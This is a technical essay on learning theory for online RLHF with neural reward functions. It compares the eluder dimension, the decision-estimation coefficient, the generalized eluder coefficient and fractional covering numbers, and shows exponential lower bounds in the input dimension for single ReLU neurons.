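# Generalized eluder coefficients, decision-estimation coefficients and information ratios for neural reward classes

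## The learning problem and the eluder dimension of a single ReLU neuron

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. The developers fit a reward function to many such judgements, so that preferred responses get higher scores, and then train the model towards responses with high scores. In online RLHF, these steps repeat. The partly trained model writes new responses, people compare them, and the developers refit the reward function on the larger set of comparisons. Because people compare only responses the model has written, the developers don't learn the reward of kinds of response it never produces.

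Theorists have proved upper bounds on the number of comparisons such a process needs before the model's responses are close to the best available. Most of these bounds contain a factor for the difficulty of exploration. The oldest such factor is the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013. For neural networks, it grows exponentially with the input dimension, even when the network is a single neuron with the ReLU activation, relu(z) = max(z, 0). The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), the generalized eluder coefficient (GEC) and the information ratio of posterior sampling are newer measures that can be much smaller. Whether they are small for neural rewards depends on which responses the learner may try and how many there are, on the shape of the network, and on how far the trained model may move from the initial model.

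### Prompts, responses and regret

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, describe the standard model. In each of T rounds a prompt x arrives at random. The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the training, picks two responses a¹ and a² and observes one bit: which of them a person preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how people choose, a¹ wins with probability

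σ( f\*(x,a¹) − f\*(x,a²) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here f\* is the true reward function, with values between 0 and 1. A response with reward 1/2 beats a response with reward 0 about 62 times in 100, so a single comparison gives fairly little information.

The learner starts with a reward class F, the set of reward functions it considers possible. For neural rewards, F contains every function that networks of a given architecture can compute. The theory assumes realizability, meaning that f\* is in F. Human preferences are unlikely to match the output of a network of known width and depth exactly, but the assumption makes the learner's problem easier, so any difficulty that appears under it cannot come from having the wrong class.

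We measure success by regret, which is the sum over the T rounds of the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the response the learner chose. Since rewards lie in [0,1], regret cannot exceed T, so a bound is informative only if it is below T. Wang and colleagues also subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The plain definition of regret omits this penalty, which changes the answers a good deal.

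We make two simplifications so that the complexity measures are easier to understand. First, we fix one prompt and represent each response by a unit vector a in d dimensions, so the reward is a function of a. Second, the learner observes a noisy reward for its chosen response instead of a comparison between two responses. Bandit theorists call this problem a structured bandit and call the responses actions.

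### Estimating a reward and choosing the data

Suppose first that someone else has chosen the actions and recorded the rewards. The estimation complexity measures how hard it is to fit a function from F to these data. For a finite class, it is about the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. For an infinite class, we replace that number with the number of functions in a cover, a finite set such that every member of F lies within ε of some function in the set.

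For neural networks this cost is moderate. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, consider fully connected ReLU networks of width W and depth L whose weights are at most B in size. They prove that the logarithm of the covering number is at most a constant times

W²L · log( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ),

and, once width and depth are both at least 60, at least a smaller constant times the same expression. W²L is roughly the number of weights, so the estimation complexity is about the parameter count times a logarithm. The logarithm does hide a factor of the depth. With width 1,000, depth 60, weights at most 1 and ε = 0.01, the network has some 60 million weights and the logarithm comes to about 420.

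Changing a neuron's weight vector θ by a distance ε changes its output relu(⟨θ,a⟩ − b) by at most ε, because a has length 1 and ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. (1 + 2/ε)^d vectors are enough to come within ε of every θ of unit length. The estimation complexity of one neuron is therefore at most d·log(1 + 2/ε), which is about 4,070 for d = 768 (the embedding width of the smallest GPT-2 model) and ε = 0.01.

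In online learning, though, the learner must collect its own data. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows why this matters with an example that has A actions and A possible reward functions. Function i assigns reward 1 to action i and reward 1/2 to every other action. The estimation complexity is only log A, but until the learner tries the right action, every reward it observes has mean 1/2, whichever of the remaining functions is true. It can therefore only try actions one after another, and its regret must be of order A, or of order T if T is smaller. No bound of the form √(T log A) can hold when A is large relative to T.

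For this reason, regret bounds in RLHF usually include one factor for the covering number and another for the eluder dimension. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves regret of order √T, multiplied by terms that depend on a variant of the eluder dimension and a quantity related to the covering number. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also expresses its statistical terms using covering numbers and eluder dimensions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) improves the dependence on T to log T when there is a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, but its bound still depends on the eluder dimension. A small covering number does not reduce the eluder dimension. For finite classes, *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) states that the number of functions controls the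 estimation part, while the eluder dimension is separate and depends on the model.

### The eluder dimension

Fix a scale ε > 0 and a true function f\* in F. Consider a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_m such that for every position t the class contains a function f_t with

|f_t(a_t) − f\*(a_t)| > ε and Σ_{i<t} ( f_t(a_i) − f\*(a_i) )² ≤ ε².

In words, f_t nearly agrees with the truth on all the earlier actions and still differs from it at the new one. The eluder dimension of F at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence, where one takes the worst case over f\* in F and over all scales ε′ ≥ ε. (Russo and Van Roy's original version compares two arbitrary members of F, not one member with the truth. It is never smaller than this one, so lower bounds carry over to it.)

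The definition is tied to a particular algorithm, upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learning, also called optimism. After each round, the learner finds the function in F with the smallest squared error on the data so far. It keeps every function whose squared error is within β² of that minimum, where β² = 8·log(|F|/δ) and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. It then plays the action with the highest optimistic value, which is the largest value any kept function assigns to that action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function is among those kept in every round. When this holds, the regret of each round is at most the chosen action's optimistic value minus its true value.

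So a round with large regret requires a function that fits the past well and is badly wrong at the new action. That is what the eluder dimension counts. Write E for its value. The number of rounds in which the gap exceeds α is at most (β²/α² + 1)·E, up to a constant in β². If one sorts the gaps from largest to smallest, the τ-th is then at most of order β·√(E/τ), and summing over τ from 1 to T gives a total of order β·√(E·T). With the value of β put in, the bound in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* reads

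Regret ≲ √( E · T · log(|F|/δ) ), with E taken at scale 1/√T.

The square root contains both E, which measures the difficulty of exploration, and log |F|, which measures the difficulty of estimation. The bound is smaller than the trivial value T only when T exceeds E log |F|.

For linear rewards ⟨θ,a⟩, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), because once the learner has good data in d independent directions, it can predict the reward in every other direction. A similar bound holds, with an extra factor of L²/μ², when the reward is an increasing function of ⟨θ,a⟩ whose slope always lies between μ and L. For a "leaky" ReLU with slope 1 on the right and 0.1 on the left, this factor is 100, which is large but does not depend on d. For the ordinary ReLU, the bound is vacuous because μ is zero.

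Neither a useless upper bound nor non-linearity alone implies that the eluder dimension is large. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the parity functions on d bits, each of which is the product of a subset of d signs. Their eluder dimension is at most d, although any representation of them as an increasing function of a linear function needs on the order of 2^(d/2) dimensions. Whether the ReLU class also has a small eluder dimension depends on its geometry.

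### A neuron with a threshold

We use two neurons as test cases, each with a parameter θ of unit length. The threshold neuron has reward relu(⟨θ,a⟩ − b) with b > 0. This reward is zero except on a small cap of actions around θ, and it peaks at 1 − b when a = θ. The zero-threshold neuron has reward relu(⟨θ,a⟩), which is positive for half of all directions. We start with the threshold neuron and set b = 1/2.

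The argument relies on the fact that a high-dimensional sphere contains a set of exponentially many directions, any two of which are at least 60 degrees apart. To see this, fix a unit vector u and consider the cap of points on the sphere whose inner product with u is at least 1/2. The fraction of the sphere in this cap equals the fraction of the unit ball's volume in the cone over the cap. The cone fits inside a ball of radius √(3/4) centred at u/2, so the fraction is at most (3/4)^(d/2), which is less than e^(−d/8).

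Let N = ⌊e^(d/16)⌋, and draw N + 1 unit vectors independently and uniformly at random. They form N(N+1)/2 ≤ N² ≤ e^(d/8) pairs, so the expected number of pairs with inner product above 1/2 is less than 1. Some draw therefore contains no such pair. Call its vectors θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_N.

Each vector serves as both the weight vector of a neuron and an action. The neuron with weights θ_i has value 1/2 at the action θ_i. At every other θ_j its value is relu(⟨θ_i,θ_j⟩ − 1/2), which is 0 because the inner product is at most 1/2. Let the neuron with weights θ₀ be the true function, and let the sequence of actions be θ₁, …, θ_N. At step t, the neuron with weights θ_t equals the true function on all earlier actions, since both are zero there, and differs from it by 1/2 at the new action. The sequence satisfies the definition at every scale below 1/2, so the eluder dimension of the threshold neuron is at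 least N, which is about e^(d/16).

This is about 22,000 for d = 160 and about 7 × 10²⁰ for d = 768. Multiplying by the estimation complexity at ε = 0.01 shows that the UCB bound for a single neuron becomes informative only after about 19 million rounds when d = 160 and about 3 × 10²⁴ rounds when d = 768. No source of feedback, human or automated, could supply the latter.

The gap between the eluder dimension and the estimation complexity is clearest if we keep only the N + 1 neurons just constructed. Li and colleagues note that the eluder dimension of a finite class is at most the number of its functions minus one. Here it reaches that maximum, N, while the estimation complexity is only log(N + 1), or about d/16. At d = 160, the eluder dimension is about 22,000 and the estimation complexity is about 10. These neurons in effect reproduce the earlier example with A actions, with A exponential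 in d.

One might hope that the problem lies in an old-fashioned definition. Recent RLHF papers tend to use a smoother one. In the version that Wang and colleagues give for direct reward feedback, each round contributes the largest value, over pairs of functions in the class, of

( f(a_t) − g(a_t) )² / ( λ + Σ_{i<t} ( f(a_i) − g(a_i) )² ),

capped at 1, and the eluder dimension is the largest total that any sequence of T actions can reach. The packing defeats this version too. For the pair θ_t and θ₀ the numerator is 1/4 and the sum in the denominator is zero, so for any λ up to 1/4 each of the first N rounds contributes a full 1. The total is at least N, or T if T is smaller.

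Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, found independently of Li and colleagues that the eluder dimension of one-layer ReLU networks is exponential in d. They also observe that using a leaky ReLU does not avoid the problem once the network has two layers, since a few leaky neurons can reproduce an ordinary one. Two are enough, because adding α times the mirror image of a leaky neuron to the neuron itself, where α is the small slope, gives zero for all negative inputs.

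### A neuron without a threshold

The zero-threshold neuron also has exponential eluder dimension, although the packing argument seems to need the flat region that the threshold creates. Without the threshold, the flat region covers only half the sphere, and two random directions are nearly orthogonal, so nothing obviously makes each neuron inactive at the others' directions, but one extra coordinate can replace the threshold.

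Take the vectors θ₀, …, θ_N as before and move to d + 1 dimensions. Turn each θ_i into an action by appending a 1 and rescaling to unit length, which gives (θ_i, 1)/√2. Turn it into a weight vector by appending −1/2 and rescaling, which gives (θ_i, −1/2)/√(5/4). The inner product of the i-th weight vector with the j-th action is

( ⟨θ_i,θ_j⟩ − 1/2 ) / √(5/2).

For i = j this is (1/2)/√(5/2) = 1/√10, or about 0.32. For i ≠ j it is zero or negative, so ReLU maps it to 0. These are the values from the threshold neuron with 1/√10 in place of 1/2, obtained by using one extra dimension. The same sequence therefore shows that the eluder dimension is at least N at every scale below 1/√10.

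Both results can be checked against the general theorem of Li and colleagues. They take all functions relu(⟨θ,x⟩ + b) with |θ|² + b² ≤ R² on the unit ball, and prove that for ε below R/4 the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). Their proof has the same structure, using neurons with threshold 1 − ε packed densely on the sphere, with each neuron zero at all the others' peaks. At a threshold of 0.9 their packing has 5^(d/2) vectors, or about 8 × 10⁵⁵ for d = 160, compared with the 22,000 found above, but the neurons then differ by only 0.1 at their peaks. At a threshold of 1/2, ε is 1/2 and their count of (1/2ε)^(d/2) is only 1, so the random draw is needed to show that the dimension is still exponential when the neurons differ by a large constant.

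Their paper also uses the extra coordinate, to remark that the ReLU class with a bias is a generalized linear model in d + 1 dimensions, so adding a single ReLU to a linear class can raise its eluder dimension from order d to exponential in d. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* states that the eluder dimension of the neuron without a bias grows as order e^d for constant ε. The exponent here, 1/16, is smaller because the scale is so coarse.

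In the neuron class, as in the packing, the functions agree on all the other actions, not only the earlier ones, so reordering the actions cannot help a learner who has to play them. Li and colleagues use the term "star number" for the length of the longest sequence with this stronger form of agreement. The star number never exceeds the eluder dimension.

The eluder dimension is a maximum over sequences of actions, but a sensible learner might avoid the bad ones. The two neurons differ greatly in this respect. With threshold 1/2, a random action in 160 dimensions earns a nonzero reward with probability at most (3/4)^80, about one in ten billion. With threshold zero, a random action earns a positive reward half the time, and each positive reward is a linear measurement of θ. The long sequence for this neuron consists of actions whose last coordinate is 1/√2, paired with weight vectors whose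 last coordinate is negative, and the learner need not stay on that slice of the sphere. The eluder dimension is exponential for both neurons, though a measure that reflects what a good learner can do ought to separate them.

### What "bounded" has to mean

The newer measures are nearly always finite, so proving that they are finite for a particular class establishes little. The DEC is the smallest worst-case value, over ways of choosing actions, of a round's expected regret minus γ times the information gained about the reward. With rewards in [0,1], a round's regret is at most 1 and the subtracted term is never negative, so the DEC is at most 1 for every class.

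The GEC has a similar ceiling. *GEC* (2022), which introduced the coefficient, defines it as the smallest number k for which the learner's summed prediction errors are at most the square root of the product of k and its summed errors on past data, plus a burn-in term. For problems with one step per round, the burn-in term is at least 2√(kT). When k = T/4, this is T, the largest possible sum of T errors between 0 and 1, so the inequality always holds. The GEC is therefore at most T/4, and a GEC of that order gives no regret bound better than the trivial one.

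Even the eluder dimension of the two neurons is finite at every fixed scale ε. The difference of two such neurons changes by at most twice the distance between actions. If three actions of an eluder sequence lay within ε/8 of one another, a difference that exceeds ε in absolute value at the last action would exceed 3ε/4 at each of the other two, and those two squares would add up to more than the ε² that the definition allows. So any ball of diameter ε/8 contains at most two actions of the sequence. About (1 + 32/ε)^d such balls cover the sphere, so the dimension is at most about 2(1 + 32/ε)^d, which is exponential in d and therefore useless as a bound.

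The growth rate in the dimension d is what matters for each measure. A measure is polynomially bounded if it grows no faster than a fixed power of d. The DEC also depends on γ, so it must fall off like C/γ, or at a comparable rate, with C polynomial in d. If it stays near a constant until γ is exponentially large in d, it fails in the same way as the eluder dimension. The GEC must be polynomial in d and grow at most logarithmically with T, and the information ratio must be polynomial in d under every prior.

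A complexity measure that is polynomial in d can still be too large for the regret bound to be useful in practice. If a measure equaled d² at d = 768 and entered the bound as the eluder dimension does, the bound would become informative after about 2.4 billion rounds, more comparisons than any group of human raters is likely to supply. The corresponding figure for the eluder dimension was 3 × 10²⁴ rounds.

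## The decision-estimation coefficient of a neuron with a threshold

In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which replaces the worst sequence of actions in the eluder dimension with the learner's best choice of actions. They proved that it bounds regret from both below and above. For the threshold neuron, the DEC is exponential in d, so no algorithm can avoid the difficulty of learning this reward.

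### A game between a learner and an opponent

The definition uses models in place of reward functions. A model M assigns to each action a the probability distribution M(a) of the reward the learner would observe there. Write f_M(a) for the mean of that distribution and a_M for the action with the highest mean. The learner begins with a reference model M̄, its current guess at the truth, and picks a probability distribution p over actions. An opponent who knows p then picks the true model M from the class 𝓜. The DEC at scale γ is the value of this game:

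dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E_{a∼p}[ f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) − γ·H²( M(a), M̄(a) ) ].

The difference f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) is the regret of playing a when M is true. H² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q, the integral of (√P − √Q)². It is 0 when P and Q are equal and 2 when no observation is possible under both. Here it measures how well one reward observed at a can show that the guess M̄ is wrong. The opponent gains from regret and loses γ times this distance. Its best choice is a model that looks like M̄ at the actions the learner is likely to play but has its good actions elsewhere. The learner tries to choose p so that no such model exists.

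The scale γ sets the weight of information relative to regret. At γ = 0 only regret counts. As γ grows, less information is needed to offset a given regret, so the DEC falls, and it falls faster for easy classes than for hard ones. The DEC of a class is the largest value over reference models M̄. Some results restrict M̄ to the class and others also allow mixtures of its members, and this choice matters for the neuron.

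If the noise has the same form under every model, the Hellinger distance is close to a rescaled squared difference of means. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a small difference, it is about (f_M(a) − f_M̄(a))²/4. Foster and colleagues give an example in which the squared difference would be misleading. One of K actions is slightly better than the rest, and the low-order binary digits of its reward encode its number. These digits barely change the mean, so only a distance between whole distributions can detect them, but they let a learner who tries the action once recognize it as the best. Regret is then of order min(K, T), which for large T is far below the √(KT) of the ordinary bandit problem.

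### A bandit with K unrelated actions

Suppose there are K actions with rewards of 0 or 1, and the learner learns nothing about the other actions from the reward at one action. The reference model gives every action a mean of 1/2. The opponent has K alternatives, where alternative i raises the mean of action i to 1/2 + Δ and keeps every other mean at 1/2.

Under alternative i, the learner's expected regret is Δ(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of playing action i. The information is at most 3Δ²p_i, because the two models differ only at action i. The opponent's best alternative is at least as good for it as one drawn at random, and on average over i the probability p_i is 1/K whatever p the learner chose. Hence

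dec_γ ≥ Δ(1 − 1/K) − 3γΔ²/K ≥ Δ/2 − 3γΔ²/K.

Setting Δ = K/(12γ) makes the right-hand side K/(48γ). This is allowed when γ ≥ K/6, since Δ cannot exceed 1/2. Foster and colleagues also prove an upper bound of K/γ using inverse gap weighting, a rule that gives an action less probability the worse it is under the reference model. The DEC is therefore of order K/γ.

If the learner instead sees the rewards of all K actions after each round, the DEC is of order 1/γ, with no dependence on K, because every action gives the same information and the learner can play the one that looks best. For problems between these two extremes, the DEC is often of order C/γ, where C acts as an effective number of actions that the learner must test separately.

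### From estimates to decisions

The upper bound on regret comes from an algorithm that Foster and colleagues call Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). Each round has three steps.

1. An estimation procedure turns all the data so far into an estimate M̂_t of the true model.
2. The learner solves the game above with M̂_t as the reference model, which yields a distribution p_t.
3. The learner draws an action from p_t, observes the reward and adds it to the data.

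The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. Let M\* be the true model and define the total estimation error as

Est = Σ_t E_{a∼p_t}[ H²( M\*(a), M̂_t(a) ) ].

Subtract γ·Est from the regret and add it back. In round t, this leaves the expected regret minus γ times the squared distance between M\*(a) and M̂_t(a). Since M\* is one of the models the opponent could have picked, and p_t is the learner's best reply to the opponent, this difference is at most dec_γ(𝓜, M̂_t). Summing over rounds gives

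Regret ≤ T · max_M̄ dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) + γ·Est.

It remains to keep Est small. For a finite class, one can use Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which predicts with an average of all the models, each weighted by the probability it gave to the past rewards. The true model starts with weight 1/|𝓜|, so the average loses at most log |𝓜| to it in total log-likelihood. The expected value of that loss is at least the expected value of Est, which is therefore at most log |𝓜|. If the DEC is at most C/γ, the regret bound becomes CT/γ + γ·log |𝓜|, and the best γ gives

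Regret ≤ 2·√( C · T · log |𝓜| ).

This has the form of the earlier bound for optimistic learning, with C in place of the eluder dimension.

### Why no algorithm does better

In the expected-regret version of the corresponding lower bound, Foster and colleagues show that for every algorithm and every γ, there is a model in the class under which the regret is at least T/6 times a "localized" DEC. In the localized DEC, the opponent may only choose models for which the regret of each action differs from its regret under M̄ by at most γ/(c·T), where c is a constant times log T.

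To see why, run the algorithm in a world where M̄ is true, and let p be the average distribution of its actions over the T rounds. The DEC is a minimum over all distributions, so there must be a model M under which p has expected regret of at least the DEC plus γ times the information. But if M were true, the algorithm would see different rewards and might play differently. If the information is small, the rewards barely distinguish M from M̄, so the algorithm plays almost the same actions and incurs the regret. If the information is larger, the change in behaviour can reduce the regret, but the γ term is large enough to offset the reduction. This last step requires localization.

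For K unrelated actions, the alternatives differ from the reference by Δ = K/(12γ). This difference satisfies the closeness condition once γ is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. At that γ, T times the DEC is also of order √(KT), which is known to be the best possible regret.

The eluder dimension has no such lower bound. Foster and colleagues prove that the DEC, with squared differences of means as its information term, is at most a constant times

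Δ + E·log²(γ)/γ, for any Δ > 0,

where E is the eluder dimension at scale Δ. A small eluder dimension thus guarantees a small DEC. The converse is false, and their counterexample is the class of concave rewards, which has exponential eluder dimension and a DEC that is polynomial in d. An exponential eluder dimension shows only that one method of proof fails. An exponential DEC rules out every algorithm.

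### The constrained version

The 2021 bounds do not quite meet. The lower bound uses localized classes, which can be much easier than the full class, and it takes its reference models from the class alone, whereas the upper bound must allow mixtures because the aggregating algorithm predicts with a mixture. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, remove both discrepancies by replacing the penalty on information with a hard limit:

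dec^c_ε(𝓜, M̄) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E_{a∼p}[ f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) ], subject to E_{a∼p}[ H²( M(a), M̄(a) ) ] ≤ ε².

The opponent may now choose any model that the learner's actions would distinguish from a reference model M̄ by at most ε². The constrained DEC of the class is the largest value of this game over all mixtures M̄ of the class's members, with M̄ itself added to the opponent's options. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable expected regret lies between T·dec^c_ε at ε = √(1/T) and T·dec^c_ε at ε = √(Est/T). The lower bound needs no localization and holds in expectation for any algorithm.

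In the K-armed case, whatever distribution p the learner picks, some action has probability at most 1/K, and the opponent can raise that action's mean by ε√(K/3) without exceeding the budget. The constrained DEC is therefore at least of order ε√K, and setting ε = √(1/T) gives regret of order √(KT) again.

For a fixed reference model and every γ, the constrained DEC is at most γε² plus the larger of dec_γ and zero. Foster, Golowich and Han show that, unlike in convex optimization, the constraint cannot in general be swapped for a penalty, so this bound need not be an equality.

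### The threshold neuron

For the neuron, Foster, Kakade and colleagues let the actions and the weight vectors range over the unit ball. The observed reward is +1 or −1 with mean relu(⟨θ,a⟩ − b), and the learner knows the threshold b. They prove that for d ≥ 16 there is a reference model such that, for every γ > 0,

dec_γ ≥ min( e^(d/8)/(24γ), 1/8 ).

This is the form K/γ of the K-armed bandit, with e^(d/8) in place of the number of actions.

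The neurons in the sphere packing cannot quite be treated as separate arms of a bandit, because an action halfway between two packed directions lies in the caps of both and tests two neurons at once. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the opponent draw θ uniformly from all unit vectors, which can only make the opponent weaker. Their reference model has mean reward zero everywhere, and it belongs to the class because θ = 0 is allowed.

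Take b = 1/2 and fix any action a. The action lies in the cap of a random θ with probability less than e^(−d/8), by the volume argument used for the packing. Outside the cap, the regret is 1/2 and the reward has the same distribution as under the reference model, so the learner gains no information. Inside it, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 3/4 times the squared mean reward, hence at most 3/16. Averaging over θ gives

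dec_γ ≥ (1/2)·(1 − e^(−d/8)) − (3/16)·γ·e^(−d/8).

The DEC therefore stays near 1/2 until γ is comparable to e^(d/8). With the constants in the published bound, it is at least 1/8 for all γ up to e^(d/8)/3, which is about 160 million for d = 160 and 1.6 × 10⁴¹ for d = 768.

The published bound also covers larger γ, but its proof then uses a neuron with threshold 1 − ε, where ε = e^(d/8)/(6γ). As γ grows, the threshold moves towards 1 and the peak of the reward shrinks. The threshold can stay at 1/2 if we shorten the weight vector to length 1/2 + ε. The peak is again ε and the cap is no larger than before, so the same calculation applies to a fixed threshold if the class contains neurons with shorter weights.

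With γ of order T, the lower bound on regret becomes min(e^(Ω(d)), T) up to constants, where Ω(d) stands for at least a constant times d. Dong and colleagues and Li and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by other methods. A direct argument also works without a complexity measure. If θ is drawn uniformly from the unit vectors and b is still 1/2, every reward is a fair coin flip independent of θ until the learner plays an action inside the cap of θ, so the learner's choices are also independent of θ until then. Over n = e^(d/8)/2 rounds, the probability of hitting the cap is therefore at most 1/2. A learner who never hits it has regret n/2, so the expected regret is at least n/4. This n is about 240 million rounds for d = 160 and about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ for d = 768.

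#### Reference models outside the class

The direct argument covers the neuron with weights of exactly unit length, the test case used so far. For this class, the DEC depends very strongly on the choice of reference models.

Suppose first that M̄ must be a unit-length neuron, with weights θ̂, and let the learner play a = θ̂ with certainty. Every neuron in the class has a maximum mean reward of 1/2. If the true weights are θ, the regret g is 1/2 minus the true mean reward at θ̂, which equals the difference between the reference and true means at that action. For rewards of ±1, the squared Hellinger distance is at least g²/4, so the value of the game is at most g − γg²/4, which never exceeds 1/γ. The DEC with reference models only from the class is therefore at most 1/γ in every dimension, the same order as for a learner who sees all rewards.

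The regret bound is still large, however, because the estimation error is large. An estimator that must name a single neuron learns little from a wrong guess beyond ruling out that neuron, and for a random θ it makes exponentially many wrong guesses. An estimator that averages over neurons has a total error of only about d times a logarithm, but its estimate is a mixture. The average of all unit-length neurons has a mean reward below e^(−d/8)/2 at every action, which is practically the zero reward of the proof above, and against this reference the DEC is exponential. The constrained DEC allows such mixtures as references, so it gives the right answer for this class. Anyone computing a DEC for neural rewards needs to check which references the calculation allows.

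For fixed d, the DEC of the neuron tends to zero as γ grows. The learner can restrict itself to a finite set of actions that comes within η of every direction, and treat them as unrelated arms. About (1 + 2/η)^d actions suffice, so the DEC is at most η + (1 + 2/η)^d/γ. With the best η, this bound falls roughly like γ^(−1/(d+1)). For d = 160 it stays above 0.1 until γ exceeds 10²¹¹. Foster and colleagues proved that for convex classes whose estimation complexity grows more slowly than T, regret of order T^q with q < 1 is possible exactly when the DEC falls like some power of 1/γ. The neuron's decay would meet that condition in every fixed dimension, so a test of this kind cannot detect exponential dependence on d.

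#### What this implies for other measures

The lower bound on regret also constrains complexity measures other than the DEC. Suppose a theorem guarantees that some algorithm has regret at most √(D·L·T), where D is the measure and L is the estimation complexity. At T = e^(d/8)/2, the regret for the threshold neuron is at least T/4, so D must be at least T/(16L). With the values of L computed earlier for ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 18,000 for d = 160 and 4 × 10³⁶ for d = 768. The same argument applies to any regret bound that is polynomial in D and d and grows more slowly than T by a factor of some fixed power of T. The generalized eluder coefficient and the information ratio must therefore also be exponential in d on this class, wherever their regret theorems apply.

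Adding models to 𝓜 while keeping the reference fixed cannot lower the DEC, because the worst case is then taken over a larger set. Any architecture that can compute all threshold neurons is therefore at least as hard to learn online as a single threshold neuron, provided that the learner may play every direction and faces no penalty for moving away from a starting policy. A polynomial bound for such an architecture requires a restriction on the actions, the weights or the policies that removes these hard cases.

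### The factor for estimation

The upper bound on regret contains the estimation error and the lower bound does not. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, restate the gap in terms of the number of rounds. Let T\*(Δ) be the smallest number of rounds in which some algorithm can bring its average regret per round down to Δ, and let T_DEC(Δ) be the smallest value of 1/ε² at which the constrained DEC is at most Δ. Under mild conditions on how the DEC grows, and ignoring logarithms,

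T_DEC(Δ) ≲ T\*(Δ) ≲ T_DEC(Δ) · log |𝓜|.

Neither bound gives the true rate for all classes. For K unrelated actions, the lower bound √(KT) is the true rate, and even a refined version of the upper bound is too large by a factor of √(log K). For linear rewards in d dimensions, the upper bound matches the true rate d√T, while the lower bound is only √(dT). Chen and colleagues trace the missing factor of √d to the method of proof. The DEC lower bound is proved by comparing the reference with one alternative at a time, as in Le Cam's two-point method. The difficulty of locating a parameter among many candidates appears only in proofs that use all the candidates together, such as those based on Fano's method.

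#### Networks with p parameters

For neural networks, the gap seems not to matter if we only ask whether the number of rounds is polynomial, though the argument for this relies on several premises, some less certain than others. The logarithm of the covering number is about p times a logarithm, where p is the number of parameters, so the two sides of the inequality differ by a factor polynomial in p. It would follow that a class of networks has polynomial T_DEC exactly when some algorithm can learn it in polynomially many rounds.

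The claim about covering numbers is sound. E2D requires a cover of the models in Hellinger distance at every action, whereas Ou and Bölcskei cover the reward functions. For rewards of ±1, the squared Hellinger distance is at most the difference of the means, so a cover of the reward functions at scale ε² suffices, which at most doubles the logarithm. The depth and the weight size appear inside that logarithm, so it stays polynomial unless the weights are doubly exponential.

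The reference models must include mixtures. The unit-length neuron shows that regret can be exponential even when the DEC is 1/γ over references from the class alone. This premise is the easiest to violate by accident, because calculations are often simpler when the reference is itself a network.

The argument also needs realizability. If no network in the class matches the true reward, each round adds some estimation error that more data cannot remove. Est then grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer shows that average regret tends to zero.

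Finally, polynomial factors can be very large. For the earlier network of width 1,000 and depth 60, the estimation complexity is of order 2.5 × 10¹⁰, and the upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds could differ by a factor of that order. These bounds also measure only the data needed, not the computing time. E2D has to solve a game over all networks in the class in every round, so it is efficient only if that game can be solved efficiently.

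Foster, Kakade and colleagues avoid the dependence on p by replacing log |𝓜| with the logarithm of the number of actions needed to include a nearly best one for every model. If the reward changes by at most Λ per unit distance, about (1 + 2Λ/ε)^d actions suffice, whatever the number of parameters. For d = 768, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 4,070 instead of 2.5 × 10¹⁰. However, the opponent may now choose any mixture of models as the truth, and the class of mixtures can have a much larger DEC.

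#### Attempts to close the gap

Chen and colleagues make progress with a quantity they call the fractional covering number. The learner commits in advance to one distribution p over actions, and the quantity is

N_frac(Δ) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of 1 / p( actions with regret at most Δ under M ).

For bandits with Gaussian noise, the number of rounds needed is at least of order log N_frac(2Δ) and at most of order N_frac(Δ/2)/Δ². A class is learnable in finitely many rounds exactly when N_frac is finite for every Δ > 0.

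The gap between these bounds is exponential, and the two test neurons show that N_frac alone cannot narrow it. For Δ below 1/2, the actions with regret at most Δ are those with ⟨θ,a⟩ ≥ 1 − Δ, both for the threshold neuron with b = 1/2 and for the zero-threshold neuron. By symmetry, the uniform distribution is the best p in both cases, so the two neurons have the same fractional covering number. This number is exponential in d, and at Δ = 1/4 its logarithm is roughly 0.41·d, or about 70 for d = 160. Yet random actions are far more informative about the zero-threshold neuron than about the threshold neuron. The DEC captures how much the bad actions help in finding the good ones, whereas the fractional covering number only describes how rare the good ones are.

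Chen and colleagues combine the two quantities to get a tighter result. Under regularity conditions and up to logarithms, T\*(Δ) is at least the larger of T_DEC(Δ) and log N_frac(2Δ), and at most the product of log N_frac(Δ/2) and T_DEC(Δ) for the class of all mixtures. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains its own mixtures, the two bounds match up to a quadratic factor. The convex case covers linear rewards, concave rewards and unrelated actions.

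Networks of a fixed size are not a convex class, since the average of two networks of width W generally needs width 2W. We also cannot drop the mixtures from the upper bound in general. Chen and colleagues point to a class of sequential decision problems with hidden states for which the number of rounds is not polynomial in T_DEC of the original class and the logarithm of the number of policies. These problems are not bandits with neural rewards, so a sharper bound may still hold for networks.

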